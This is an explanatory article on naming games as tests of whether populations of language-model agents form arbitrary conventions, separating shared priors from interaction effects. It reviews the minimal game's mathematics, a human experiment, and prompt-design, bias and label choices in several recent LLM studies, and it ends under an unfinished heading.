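# Naming games with arbitrary labels as tests of convention formation among language models

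## The naming game and what it is meant to separate

A naming game is a coordination game played by a population in pairs. Two members meet, each picks a label, such as a letter or a random string, and both score if the labels match. They then move on to other partners. Populations often come to agree on a label, even though no label scores higher than another, nobody directs the players, and nobody gets extra points when the whole population agrees. Researchers in linguistics, physics and sociology have used the game since the 1990s to study how words and customs spread without a central authority. More recently, they have run it with large language models as the players.

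Agreement among language models is hard to interpret because the agents are usually copies of one model. Suppose every copy, offered the labels F and Q, picks F 90% of the time before interacting with any other agent. Two copies choosing independently will then match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of their pairings. The population would look close to consensus from the scores alone, although no agent has influenced another.

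A shared prior is a preference that all agents hold from the start because they run on the same model or on similar training data. An interaction effect is a difference in outcome that arises because agents respond to one another, while the model and the labels stay the same. Researchers try to tell the two apart by starting the same population from scratch many times. A shared prior pushes every run towards the same label. If everyone agrees on F in one run and on Q in the next, the agents' initial preferences alone cannot explain the agreement. But if every run ends on F, the agents may still have strongly influenced one another, amplifying a preference that was slight at first.

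### Coordination and convention

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), based his account of social conventions on coordination problems. In these situations, people's interests largely coincide, but there are at least two good ways to coordinate and each person must guess which one the others will choose. The simplest case has two players and two labels. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

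| | B picks F | B picks Q |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks F** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Q** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, because neither player can do better by changing labels while the other does not. The payoffs are the same in both cells, so the players cannot use them to choose between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) notes that one ambitious theory of rational choice in such games prescribes that each player randomise, which would make them match half the time.

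On Lewis's definition, a regularity in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold, and when it is common knowledge in the population that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
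5. There is some incompatible regularity to which everyone would have preferred general conformity, had at least all but one conformed to that one instead.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view in philosophy. In a naming game, a convention is then a label that everyone in the population uses and expects others to use, although another label would have worked as well.

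Lewis also asked how people reach a convention when they cannot discuss it. Two of his answers are salience and precedent. Salience leads people to choose the option that stands out. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York without making arrangements, most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis insists that people reason their way to such a choice alone, each guessing what the others will expect. Precedent leads people who met at some place last week to go back there this week, because it worked and because each expects the other to remember. Strangers can therefore coordinate through salience without influencing one another, but precedent ordinarily requires a shared past. Naming games use meaningless labels to try to remove salience, so that players have to rely on precedent.

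Lewis's definition does not settle whether a label that all copies of a model favour from the start can be a convention, though it could qualify because another label would have earned the same payoff. Tyler Burge, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, requires a population's conventions to come about by historical accident and not by biological, psychological or sociological law. A preference that training fixed in every copy looks much more like the result of such a law than like an accident. Other philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely each outcome was to emerge, which suits a repeatable experiment. If one label wins all of forty runs, the outcome was hardly arbitrary, whereas if four labels win ten runs each, the outcome is about as uncertain as two tosses of a fair coin.

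### The minimal naming game

The game goes back to the artificial-intelligence researcher Luc Steels, who studied how a community of artificial agents could build a vocabulary by itself in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995). In the robotic version that *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) describes, the agents pick out objects by sight, give them random names and try those names on each other, often failing at first. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues reduced the game to a model simple enough to analyse with statistical physics. Physicists call this model the minimal naming game.

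There are N agents and one object to name. Each agent has an inventory of the labels it currently associates with the object. Every inventory starts empty. At each step, two randomly chosen agents interact, one as speaker and one as hearer.

1. The speaker picks a label at random from its inventory and transmits it. If its inventory is empty, it invents a new label.
2. If the hearer already has that label, the game is a success, and both agents delete every other label they have.
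3. If the hearer does not have it, the game is a failure. The hearer adds the label to its inventory, and the speaker's inventory stays as it was.

Any agent can meet any other, so the population is well mixed. There are so many possible labels that two agents almost never invent the same one. Agents don't track which label has done best or try to work out which is popular.

The run below illustrates the rules with four agents and two invented labels, "ka" and "mo". The last four columns give each agent's inventory after the game.

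| Game | Speaker → hearer | Label | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | ka (new) | failure | ka | ka | – | – |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | mo (new) | failure | ka | ka | mo | mo |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | ka | failure | ka | ka | mo, ka | mo |
| 4 | 4 → 1 | mo | failure | ka, mo | ka | mo, ka | mo |
| 5 | 3 → 1 | ka | success | ka | ka | ka | mo |
| 6 | 1 → 4 | ka | failure | ka | ka | ka | mo, ka |
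| 7 | 2 → 4 | ka | success | ka | ka | ka | ka |

After game 4 the two labels are tied, with three agents having each. In game 5 agent 3, which has both, randomly picks "ka". Agent 1 recognises it, and both agents drop "mo", which now survives only with agent 4. If agent 3 had picked "mo", the rest of the table could have been the same with the labels swapped. Agent 4 could still have spoken next and spread "mo" again, but "ka" was now more likely to win. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the rules are the same for every label and chance determines which one wins.

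Larger populations go through the same stages. At first most agents who meet have empty inventories, so they invent labels, about N/2 in all. Then the labels spread through failed games and inventories grow, while success remains rare. Baronchelli and colleagues found that in this stage the probability of success after t games is about 3t/N². Finally, inventories overlap enough for successes to become common, each success removes competing labels, and the population reaches agreement quite suddenly. The number of games this final transition takes grows as N to the power 5/4, more slowly than the length of the whole process, so the transition looks more abrupt in a large population.

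The population always reaches consensus eventually. From any state, one agent could by chance speak twice to each of the other N − 1 agents and use the same label every time. The first game ensures that the hearer has the label, and the second makes it the hearer's only label. So there is always at least some chance p > 0 of consensus within 2(N − 1) games, which is six games when N is 4. The chance that the population still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, though the proof doesn't show how long consensus takes.

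For the waiting time, Baronchelli and colleagues ran simulations and found that the number of games needed for consensus grows as N^(3/2). A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Say that each agent has about m labels when inventories are at their fullest. With N/2 labels in circulation, a hearer knows the speaker's label with probability of about m divided by N/2, or 2m/N. A failure adds one label to the population's total, and a success removes about 2m of them. At the peak, gains and losses balance:

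1 ≈ (2m/N) × 2m, so m is of order √N.

Each agent thus has to store around √N labels, and the whole population N^(3/2). The probability of success at that moment is of order 1/√N, and setting it equal to 3t/N² gives a time t of order N^(3/2). Going from 25 agents to 100 therefore multiplies the number of games by eight. Larger populations also have more games going on, so researchers usually count time in population rounds of N pairwise interactions. Measured that way, consensus time grows as √N, and the same fourfold increase in agents only doubles it.

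Populations can also reach agreement through drift, which is movement towards agreement that comes only from the randomness of individual choices. If agents simply copy whomever they meet, each label's share rises and falls at random until everyone uses the same label. A label that is ahead can easily fall behind again, and consensus takes a number of rounds proportional to N. The naming game's rules instead amplify a lead, so in a large population that starts with two labels, almost any initial imbalance decides the winner. This matters for work with language models, because a tiny initial preference for one label could decide the winner just as a chance lead could.

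### The experiment with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested the theory on human volunteers recruited online. Each participant saw a picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it, while a partner did the same. Each earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't, though no balance could go below zero. Both then saw what the other had typed, and each went on to name the same face with another partner. Both players chose at the same time, whereas the minimal game has a speaker and a hearer. Participants did not know how many people were playing or who their partners were, and they earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

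What varied was who could meet whom. In one condition the players formed a ring, each with the four nearest players as possible partners. In another, each had four possible partners that the experimenters had assigned at random. In the third the population was well mixed. The main groups had 24 or 48 people, with one well-mixed group of 96, and the trials lasted between 25 and 40 rounds on average. (A round here means that each person plays once on average, which is N/2 interactions and so half a population round.)

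Every well-mixed population reached a global convention, and no other population did. With 24 players, the winning name passed 60% of the population by round 12 and reached everyone between rounds 20 and 22. The group of 96 typed 120 different names and still converged on a similar timescale. In the rings and the random networks, no name ever had more than 45% of the players. The most popular name averaged 30% in the rings and 33% in the random networks, against 96% in the well-mixed groups. Players on the rings did better at first because they met the same few partners again and quickly agreed with them, but these local agreements then kept one another from spreading.

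The failures may be due to too little time. In Centola and Baronchelli's simulations of the minimal game with 48 agents, the random network reached consensus after about 180 rounds and the ring after more than 1,000. Volunteers would not have played for that long. The model's rules otherwise described the players well, since 95% of the names people typed were consistent with those rules, given what each person had seen so far.

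People also have shared priors, so a popular name might have had an advantage. To check this, Centola and Baronchelli ran two further trials in which participants chose from a fixed list of ten common girls' names, shuffled for each person. The results looked the same as before. This supports the claim that a population converges even when everyone has the same ten options, but it does not show that the ten names had equal chances. "Sophia" was the most popular name for American baby girls in 2012, and shuffling the list does not remove any advantage that popularity gave it. Testing whether "Sophia" wins more than its share would require running the well-mixed game dozens of times, with new participants each time. This is much easier with software than with people, which is largely why researchers using language models can study which label wins as well as whether one does.

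In a follow-up to the human work, the experimenters planted confederates who kept entering a rival name after a convention had formed (Centola, 2018, *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*).

### Agents that run on a language model

A language model computes probabilities for what comes next in a text, and software draws from those probabilities to produce an answer. The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so an ordinary script keeps a record for each of the N "agents" in these experiments, rather than running each agent as a continuous program with its own memory. When an agent's turn comes, the script sends the model a prompt containing the rules of the game and that agent's recent history, reads the label from the answer and updates the record. It then calls the same model for the partner, with the partner's history in the prompt. If two agents run on one model, their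 records are the only lasting difference between them.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the human experiment along these lines. Each prompt listed the agent's last few interactions, with its own label, its partner's label, whether they matched, and the points. The memory window, H, is the number of interactions listed. The memory is empty at the start of a run, so all agents on the same model are identical at that point.

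Such an agent's behavior can be written as a choice rule, which gives the probability that the model picks each label given the contents of its memory. Training produces this rule, so in one sense it produces everything that happens in a population of language models. It is more useful to ask which part of training is responsible for the outcome, and there are three quite different candidates.

A model with an empty memory may pick one label more often than the others, which is called individual bias. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, individual agents with no history chose "A" far more often than any other letter, and the population settled on "A" every time. A bias this strong can produce agreement by itself, so the agreement is not evidence that the agents formed a convention.

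Models also have habits about what to do after a match or a mismatch. The agents that Ashery and colleagues tested nearly always repeated a label that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. Such a habit is neutral between labels if exchanging F and Q everywhere in the memory also exchanges the probabilities of choosing them. A neutral habit can bring a population to agreement without favouring any particular outcome, much as the deletion rule does in the minimal game. But a habit can also favour one label, for example if a success with F counts for more than a success with Q, which a test with an empty memory would miss.

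Models differ in these habits. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept the rules of the minimal game but let a language model decide whether the hearer accepts the speaker's label. They drew the labels from 10,000 English words. At the highest randomness setting, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) accepted words that were not in its inventory about half the time early in a run. Microsoft's Phi-3 (14 billion) almost never did that, but it turned down about 70% of the words it already had. Some of those refusals may be due to the prompt, which asked whether to add the word to the list. "No" is a sensible answer when the word is already there. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another phrasing could shift the rates, so the exact numbers are uncertain, and much of how an agent reacts can depend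 on the prompt.

**Prior exposure to the game.** Papers on naming games have been public for years, so a model's training data may well include them. A model that recognises the set-up could reproduce the outcome described in those papers, a possibility researchers call data leakage. Lewis described a similar case among people, in which a shared story can take the place of shared experience. If someone tells a friend about people who got separated in the subway and met again at Charles Street, and the two friends later get separated in the same way, both may go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true.

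Arbitrary labels directly address only a model's preference for particular labels. A model should be less likely to have a favourite among random strings than among labels like "A" or "Sophia", although only testing an agent alone can show that it has none. The model will still tend to repeat whatever label succeeded last time. A prompt about two players who earn points for choosing the same option also describes the published experiment just as clearly, whatever the options are called.

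## Setting up a naming game for language models

Almost all the information a language-model agent has about a naming game comes from its prompt, so the wording of the prompt is part of the experiment. Most later designs change one or two steps of the set-up that Ashery and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in May 2025.

### The protocol of Ashery and colleagues

A script creates an empty record for each of N agents and fixes a pool of W labels. It then repeats four steps until the run ends:

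1. It draws two agents at random from the whole population.
2. It sends the model a separate prompt for each agent, with the rules, the labels in a freshly shuffled order, and that agent's last H interactions.
3. It reads one label from each answer. Neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own.
4. It compares the two labels, gives both agents 100 points for a match or takes 50 from both for a mismatch, and adds the interaction to both records.

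The prompt describes a "multi-round partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2 that lasts 100 rounds. Each player's objective is to maximise its own points, conditional on the other player's behavior. After the rules, the prompt lists the past rounds, one per line, and Player 1's current score, and it ends with the question of which value Player 1 should pick. The model is therefore an outside adviser, and the script treats its advice as Player 1's move.

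The prompt falsely describes a single Player 2 who stays for 100 rounds. The partner usually changes from one interaction to the next, and the script lists every partner under the same name. The prompt also never mentions a population. Ashery and colleagues designed it this way to give agents a reason to match their partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group. The models seem to take the description literally. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether the prompt involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent.

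Pairing agents at random is important because it separates those that have just mismatched and would probably do so again. In a two-label version with Llama 3.1, agents whose first interaction failed switched labels 97.3% of the time. If the script paired the same two agents again right after they had mismatched on Q and M, both would usually switch, and they would mismatch again about 95% of the time.

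Once the memory window holds H entries, the script drops the oldest whenever it adds a new one. It also totals the points in the window, because language models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic.

Ashery and colleagues told the model to think step by step, but also to give the label before the reason. They chose this order because any reasoning written before the decision could express the model's own preferences and so influence the decision. They also capped answers at six tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for little more than the label, so any effect of the step-by-step instruction could not have come from written reasoning. The results describe models that answer immediately, and a model that first writes out long reasoning might play differently.

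To check that the models understood the prompt, Ashery and colleagues replayed games from real runs and asked questions about them. The questions covered the rules (what is the highest payoff in a single round?), the sequence of events (what did a player choose in round 3?), and totals (how many times did a player choose F?). They tested each model on roughly 100 replayed interactions. Accuracy was nearly always above 80% and usually close to 100%. The exception was Llama 2, which was poor at counting how often a player had used a label, often because it mixed up the players or counted both of them. Understanding the rules did not guarantee cooperative play. Ashery and colleagues report that agents sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to inflict one, although a mismatch penalizes both players equally.

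### The baseline result

The standard case had 24 agents, ten letters and a window of five interactions. Ashery and colleagues ran it on Meta's Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (both 2024), each with 70 billion parameters, and on the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

Global conventions formed with all four models. At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, and then one letter quickly took over. Populations of three of the models shared a convention by population round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Fifteen rounds with 24 agents are 360 interactions, or 30 per agent on average, so by then the window covered only the last sixth of a typical agent's history. The minimal naming game, restricted to the same ten labels, produced a similar curve.

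Ashery and colleagues describe these curves as averages of 40 runs. They counted which letter won in 40 runs for each of the two Llama 3 models, but in only 27 for Claude and 20 for Llama 2. These are plenty of runs to show that populations converge, but rather few for estimating how often each of ten letters wins.

They also varied the population size and the pool size, but only with Llama 3. Populations of up to 200 agents still reached consensus, in a similar number of population rounds. This is consistent with the √N slowdown of the minimal game, which arises because a larger population invents more labels, whereas the pool here does not grow with the population.

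Consensus also formed when agents could choose from all 26 letters, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The full alphabet includes "A", which lone agents strongly prefer. The sampling settings may also have limited the choice, since Ashery and colleagues let the model draw only from its ten most likely next tokens. If they kept that setting for these runs, the model could have produced at most ten of the 26 letters in response to any one prompt.

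### Choices in the design

The first choice is whether to offer a reward. Suppose an agent's partner will pick a given label with probability p. Picking that label then earns, on average,

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

An agent's expected score is highest when it picks the label its partner is most likely to pick, and this holds for any reward and penalty as long as a match earns more than a mismatch. The exact numbers should therefore not matter to an agent that maximises its points, although they could still matter to a language model that reacts to the wording. Ashery and colleagues' reward and penalty have the same two-to-one ratio as those in the experiment with people, which makes the two easier to compare. A reward also gives the agents a clear reason to coordinate.

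The drawback of awarding points is that the experimenter supplies the motive. Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that much research on norms among language models explicitly writes the stakes into the agents, and so cannot reveal any stakes the models bring from training. They propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and checking whether the regularity disappears. In a naming game, that would mean removing the points and changing nothing else. Some designers, including Tanaka, offer no reward. If agents still come to agree, they are probably imitating their partners or continuing a pattern in the prompt. A failure to agree is harder to interpret, because the agents had no indication that they were supposed to match.

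Designers also decide how many decisions models make in each interaction. When both agents choose at once, as in Ashery and colleagues' version, there are two decisions, both agents have the same role, and both learn from every outcome. People have also played the game this way. In the speaker-and-hearer version, a script can supply the label, and the model only decides whether to accept it. This needs one model call per interaction instead of two and is close to a game that physicists have already solved. But the model never chooses what to say, which is the most important choice in the other version.

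An agent's record can be a history or an inventory. An inventory lists the labels the agent knows, but not how often or how recently it encountered each one. In the two-label minimal game that *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses for comparison, an agent that has heard at least one label can be in only three states, knowing one label, the other, or both. A history of five interactions with two labels has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible versions, because each interaction has four possible outcomes. A history therefore gives the model much more information to respond to, and the designer has many more cases to check.

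The extra detail does seem to affect play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks, with ten letters, the same payoffs and windows of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They compared the agents' choices with two standard models of learning. In fictitious play, an agent expects its next partner to behave as its recent partners did, and picks the best reply. In reinforcement learning, it picks the label that has earned it the most on average. Say an agent's only interaction so far is one where it picked P and its partner picked J. Fictitious play predicts J next. Reinforcement learning only predicts that the agent will avoid P, since P has lost it 50 points and the other nine letters are all untried. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play described the agents well, which suggests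 that agents pay attention to what their partners picked and not just to their own payoffs. A record without the partners' labels would take that information away. (With only two labels, both rules predict a switch to the partner's label after a first failure, so this case could not tell them apart.)

A short window also limits the number of possible histories. With two labels and a window of five interactions, there are only 1,365, counting the shorter ones at the start of a run. Researchers can give the model each history once, record the probabilities of its answers, and simulate the game from that table without calling the model again. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses this method, reusing choice rules from four models, because live calls would cost too much in large populations running for up to 100,000 population rounds. With ten labels,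 there would be 100⁵, or ten billion, full five-interaction histories alone.

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model with an empty memory picks F 55% of the time and Q 45%. At temperature 0.5, it picks F about 60% of the time, at 0.1 about 88%, and at 0.05 about 98%. A population at very low temperature can therefore agree almost perfectly from the first interaction because of a preference that would hardly be noticeable at temperature 1. Ashery and colleagues used 0.5, while Mehdizadeh and Hilbert kept the provider's default. The default is closer to how people normally use the model, but the provider could change it without notice. A check for individual bias has to use the same temperature as the game.

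Finally, the experiment needs a rule for when a population has agreed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) presents SILICA, a set of five social experiments for language models that includes a naming game with 24 agents. SILICA records a convention once 95% of the last 50 interactions match, and ends the game after 3,000 interactions if none has formed. This rule tolerates an occasional odd answer, which is sensible when answers are random. But agents with a strong shared prior can also meet it without influencing each other, for example if each one picks the same label 97.5% of the time. In SILICA's baseline, six of the twelve models met the rule at 50 interactions, the earliest possible point, partly because every agent saw the names in the same order. De Nobili and colleagues instead wait until only one label survives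 anywhere in the population. This rule is unambiguous, but a single agent with a leftover label can keep it from being met for a long time.

| Study | Agent's record | Reward for matching | What the model decides | Temperature | When a run counts as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Last 5 interactions | +100 / −50 | Both agents' labels | 0.5 | Every agent keeps producing the same label |
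| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Last 2, 5 or 10 interactions | +100 / −50 | Both agents' labels | Provider's default | Fixed length of 1,600 interactions |
| Bin Tareaf | Last 5 interactions | Yes | Both agents' labels | 0.7 | 95% of the last 50 interactions match |
| De Nobili and colleagues | Inventory of labels | None | Whether the hearer accepts | 0.05 to 2.0 | One label left |

### A hearer that answers yes or no

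De Nobili and colleagues published the most thoroughly analysed speaker-and-hearer design in August 2026. The script follows the minimal game, with English words as labels, until the hearer has to respond. It then prompts the model with the hearer's inventory and the question "Do we add w to the list?", with the speaker's word in place of w. If the model answers yes, the round counts as a success and the script deletes every other word from both inventories. If it answers no, the round counts as a failure and the script adds the word to the hearer's inventory unless it is already there.

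In the minimal game, the hearer accepts exactly those words that it already has. A language model can make two kinds of error, so two rates describe it:

- π is the probability of a yes when the word is in the hearer's inventory.
- φ is the probability of a yes when it isn't.

The minimal game has π = 1 and φ = 0. If π is below 1, the hearer sometimes fails to settle on a word that both agents know. If φ is above 0, the hearer sometimes drops all its own words for one it has never seen.

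De Nobili and colleagues worked out which combinations lead to agreement when only two words, A and B, remain in a very large population. Some agents have only A, some only B, and some both. Suppose A is ahead, and measure its lead as the number of agents with only A minus the number with only B. Meetings between an A-only agent and a B-only agent cancel out on average, because each kind is equally likely to be the speaker. What remains is the meetings between an agent with both words and an agent with just one. Take the A-only agents first:

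- If the A-only agent speaks, the hearer accepts A with probability π and drops B. The lead grows by π on average.
- If the agent with both words speaks, it says A half the time. The hearer accepts with probability π, and the speaker drops B. This adds π/2.
- The other half of the time it says B. If the hearer refuses, it adds B to its inventory and the lead shrinks by 1. If it accepts, it goes from A-only to B-only, which costs 2, and the speaker drops A, which costs 1 more. This subtracts (1 − φ)/2 + 3φ/2.

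The total is (3π − 2φ − 1)/2. B-only agents have the same effect in the opposite direction, but there are fewer of them. So A's lead grows when

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0,

and shrinks when the left-hand side is negative. If φ is zero, π has to be above one third.

When π and φ are both 1, the hearer always copies the speaker, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero and the population can reach agreement only by drift. When π and φ are equal but below 1, the hearer's answer doesn't depend on its inventory, and the left-hand side is always negative. A lead can therefore grow only if the model's answer depends on the words the agent already has. Naming games are meant to detect this kind of dependence on past interactions.

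De Nobili and colleagues tested three small open models in populations of up to 150 agents, with 10 to 15 runs per setting, and found three types of hearer. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) is permissive. As the temperature rises, it accepts more unknown words and fewer known ones, and consensus takes about four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest. Mistral 7B is nearly deterministic and, apart from a few errors early in a run, behaves like the minimal game at every temperature. Phi-3 is conservative, rejecting many known words and accepting few unknown ones.

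The table below puts their measured rates into the condition.

| Model and temperature | π | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, any | about 1 | about 0 | about 2 | Consensus, at much the same speed throughout |
| Llama 3.1, 2.0, early in the run | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.35 | Many words persisted for a long time |
| Llama 3.1, 2.0, late in the run | 0.55 | falling towards 0 | rising towards 0.65 | Consensus |
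| Phi-3, 0.05 | 0.75 | about 0 | 1.25 | No consensus within 175,000 interactions |
| Phi-3, 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.16 to −0.20 | Consensus |

The condition works well for Mistral and Llama. With Llama's π at 0.55, the sign changes once φ drops below about 0.33, which is consistent with a population that stalls and then becomes ordered.

The prediction fails for Phi-3 at temperature 2.0, where the population agreed when it should have stayed divided. De Nobili and colleagues put the value at about −0.1, leaving φ out, and point out that the threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large population and that the measured rates change during a run. A simpler explanation may also be that near consensus, most hearers have only one word and hear it again, so refusing it changes nothing but still lowers the measured π. Agreement depends on π for hearers with several words, which could well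 be above one third.

Phi-3 at temperature 0.05 is less of a contradiction, because the condition describes two competing words and does not predict how long agreement takes. But it conflicts with De Nobili and colleagues' summary that every population reached consensus. They also report about seven distinct words across the whole population when agents had more than 30 words each, which is possible only if the inventories contain repeats. If the script added refused words a second time, contrary to the stated rule, a model that often refuses known words would fill its inventories with copies. The Phi-3 results are hard to rely on until someone checks this.

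Using English words limits what the design can show about conventions, because models may accept some words more readily than others, and π and φ average over all of them. The experiment shows much more about how a population reaches agreement than about whether the winning word was arbitrary.

### The dispute over pruning

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that Ashery and colleagues' result is partly built into the code. They point to a line that deletes every label except the matching one from an agent's inventory after a match. With no alternatives left, they argue, it is trivial that the model picks the same label next time. The paper's title refers to their other objection, which is about what the models learned in training.

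In their reply, Ashery and colleagues defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that agreement across the whole population still needs explaining, since many pairs first settle on different labels, and agents who stick to their first success can make wider agreement harder. This happened in the experiment with people, among players in ring networks. Ashery and colleagues also note that pruning treats all labels alike, so it cannot explain why some win more often than others.

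The published description of the experiment suggests that the script did not prune the language models' memories, although both sides argue as if it had. Each agent keeps a sliding list of its last H interactions, including failures, and every prompt offers the full pool of labels. Ashery and colleagues report choice probabilities for a history in which an agent first played Q against M and then matched on M. Pruning after the match would have removed the Q from this history.

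The code's documentation and the published histories together make it likely that the pruning rule applied only to the theoretical curve that Ashery and colleagues used for comparison. The disputed line is in NG_module.py. In the copy of the code that the GitHub user cjbarrie hosts as *AI-norms*, the documentation describes that file as a tool for generating data from the theoretical minimal naming game, and lists a different script for running language models through an online service. That script could still use code from NG_module.py, so the documentation alone does not settle the matter.

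In that case, the tendency to repeat a successful label came from the models. In the two-label version, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a label that had succeeded in their first interaction 99.4% of the time, even though the other label was still available. A critic could fairly say that such a strong habit makes convergence unsurprising, but the habit was measured in the model rather than scripted by the software. The objection applies much better to the design of De Nobili and colleagues, where the software deletes the other words after every yes.

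### How easily a prompt changes the result

Bin Tareaf tested how much small changes in the prompt matter in SILICA by changing one feature at a time, with 30 baseline runs per model for most models and 10 runs for each change. In the baseline game, eight of the twelve models formed a convention in every run, two did so in 90% of runs, and two never did.

One of the changes was to the persona, a short description in the prompt of who the agent is. When Bin Tareaf laid out the same description as a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs in which Phi-3 mini formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Changing the persona's content had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which never formed a convention with the plain persona but did so in every run with a self-interested one. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten runs.

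The Llama result is a reason for caution about negative findings. One change to the prompt is enough to make this model form conventions every time, but someone who ran only the baseline would conclude that it cannot form them. Ashery and colleagues' instruction that every agent maximise its own points may also be relevant, because it is close to giving each agent a self-interested persona. But their Llama 3.1 was a much larger version, so the comparison is only suggestive.

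Some models are less sensitive to these changes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models always formed a convention, and its older Qwen1.5 never did, regardless of the changes. Across all of SILICA's repeated games, changes to the content of the prompt shifted behavior significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes to its form did so in only 8 of 71.

The way a script handles invalid replies can also affect the result. When a model's reply was not a valid name, SILICA originally recorded the first name on the list. Every agent had the same list, so two invalid replies counted as a match. Bin Tareaf found the problem while reading transcripts, and in a follow-up experiment had the script pick a random name instead.

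Ashery and colleagues also tested two other versions of their prompt, one written as a narrative and one as bullet points. Populations reached consensus with both, again favouring one label over the other. But the researchers ran this check only on Llama 3, so it provides little evidence about how the other three models would have responded.

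## Choosing labels and checking that a lone agent has no favourite

A model can favour a label that means nothing in the game. The clearest example is the letter "A". Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3 agents picked it most often in 480 choices made with an empty memory, and it became the convention in the 20 populations that used the whole alphabet.

"A" may be favoured because it comes first in the alphabet, because it usually marks the first option in a multiple-choice question, or because it is a common English word. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Ashery and colleagues left "A" out of their standard pool of ten letters, but a model could still prefer some of the remaining letters to others.

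### Letters, words and random strings

Single letters are convenient because a model can usually produce one as a single token, which makes the answer easy to read and its probability easy to measure. The drawback is that every model has learned the order of the alphabet, which can lead models to the same choice even if they have never interacted. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models from five developers write programs to play cooperative games, and paired each program with programs by other models. In one game, a player holding card 1 or card 2 can signal which it has by playing A or C. The code "A for 1, C for 2" works exactly as well as its reverse, and a player can avoid relying on either code by making a safe move that scores 8 points. The programs averaged 9.5 points out of a possible 10, because the models had independently matched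 alphabetical order to numerical order.

This doesn't always work. In another game, the signal was a light and the message was "cat" or "dog". Some programs put "on" before "off" and so used "on" for "cat", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and used "off" for "cat".

Ordinary words have more associations than letters do. Some words are much more common than others, and some pairs have a customary order, such as Alice and Bob, which Ashery and colleagues also used.

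Random strings remove most of this. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, use five-letter strings such as "fmhja" and "vokhg", and conclude that prior knowledge plays no role in their game. The strings have no meaning, but a model still has to build each one out of tokens, and it may find one opening token more probable than another. Ashery and colleagues ran into this problem with random six-character strings, and had to keep drawing pairs until they found one whose two strings the model chose about equally often.

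Some artificial learners cannot have a favourite label. In *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026), software attaches invented words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" to images, but no part of the system reads the words as text, so swapping two of them changes nothing. A language model has to read the labels to play, so researchers have to measure whether it favours any of them.

### Shuffling the list

A model may also prefer a position in the list, such as the top. Suppose each agent takes the first of ten labels 40% of the time and otherwise picks any of the ten at random. If all agents see the same list, each picks the first label 46% of the time, and two agents match in about 24% of their pairings. If each agent gets its own random order, the match rate falls to 10%, because the top label is usually different for each agent.

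The two agents in an interaction need separately shuffled lists of labels, as in Ashery and colleagues' script. If both saw the same list, reshuffled for each interaction, they would still match 24% of the time, though the label they matched on would vary between interactions. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has copies of one model play one-off games without communicating, and rotates the labels to control for position.

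Shuffling does not change what the model prefers. An agent that always took the top item would pick every label equally often over many shuffled lists, so it would look neutral. A model that reasons before answering could also undo the shuffle by sorting the labels alphabetically, even if they are random strings.

### How a fixed list misled an experiment

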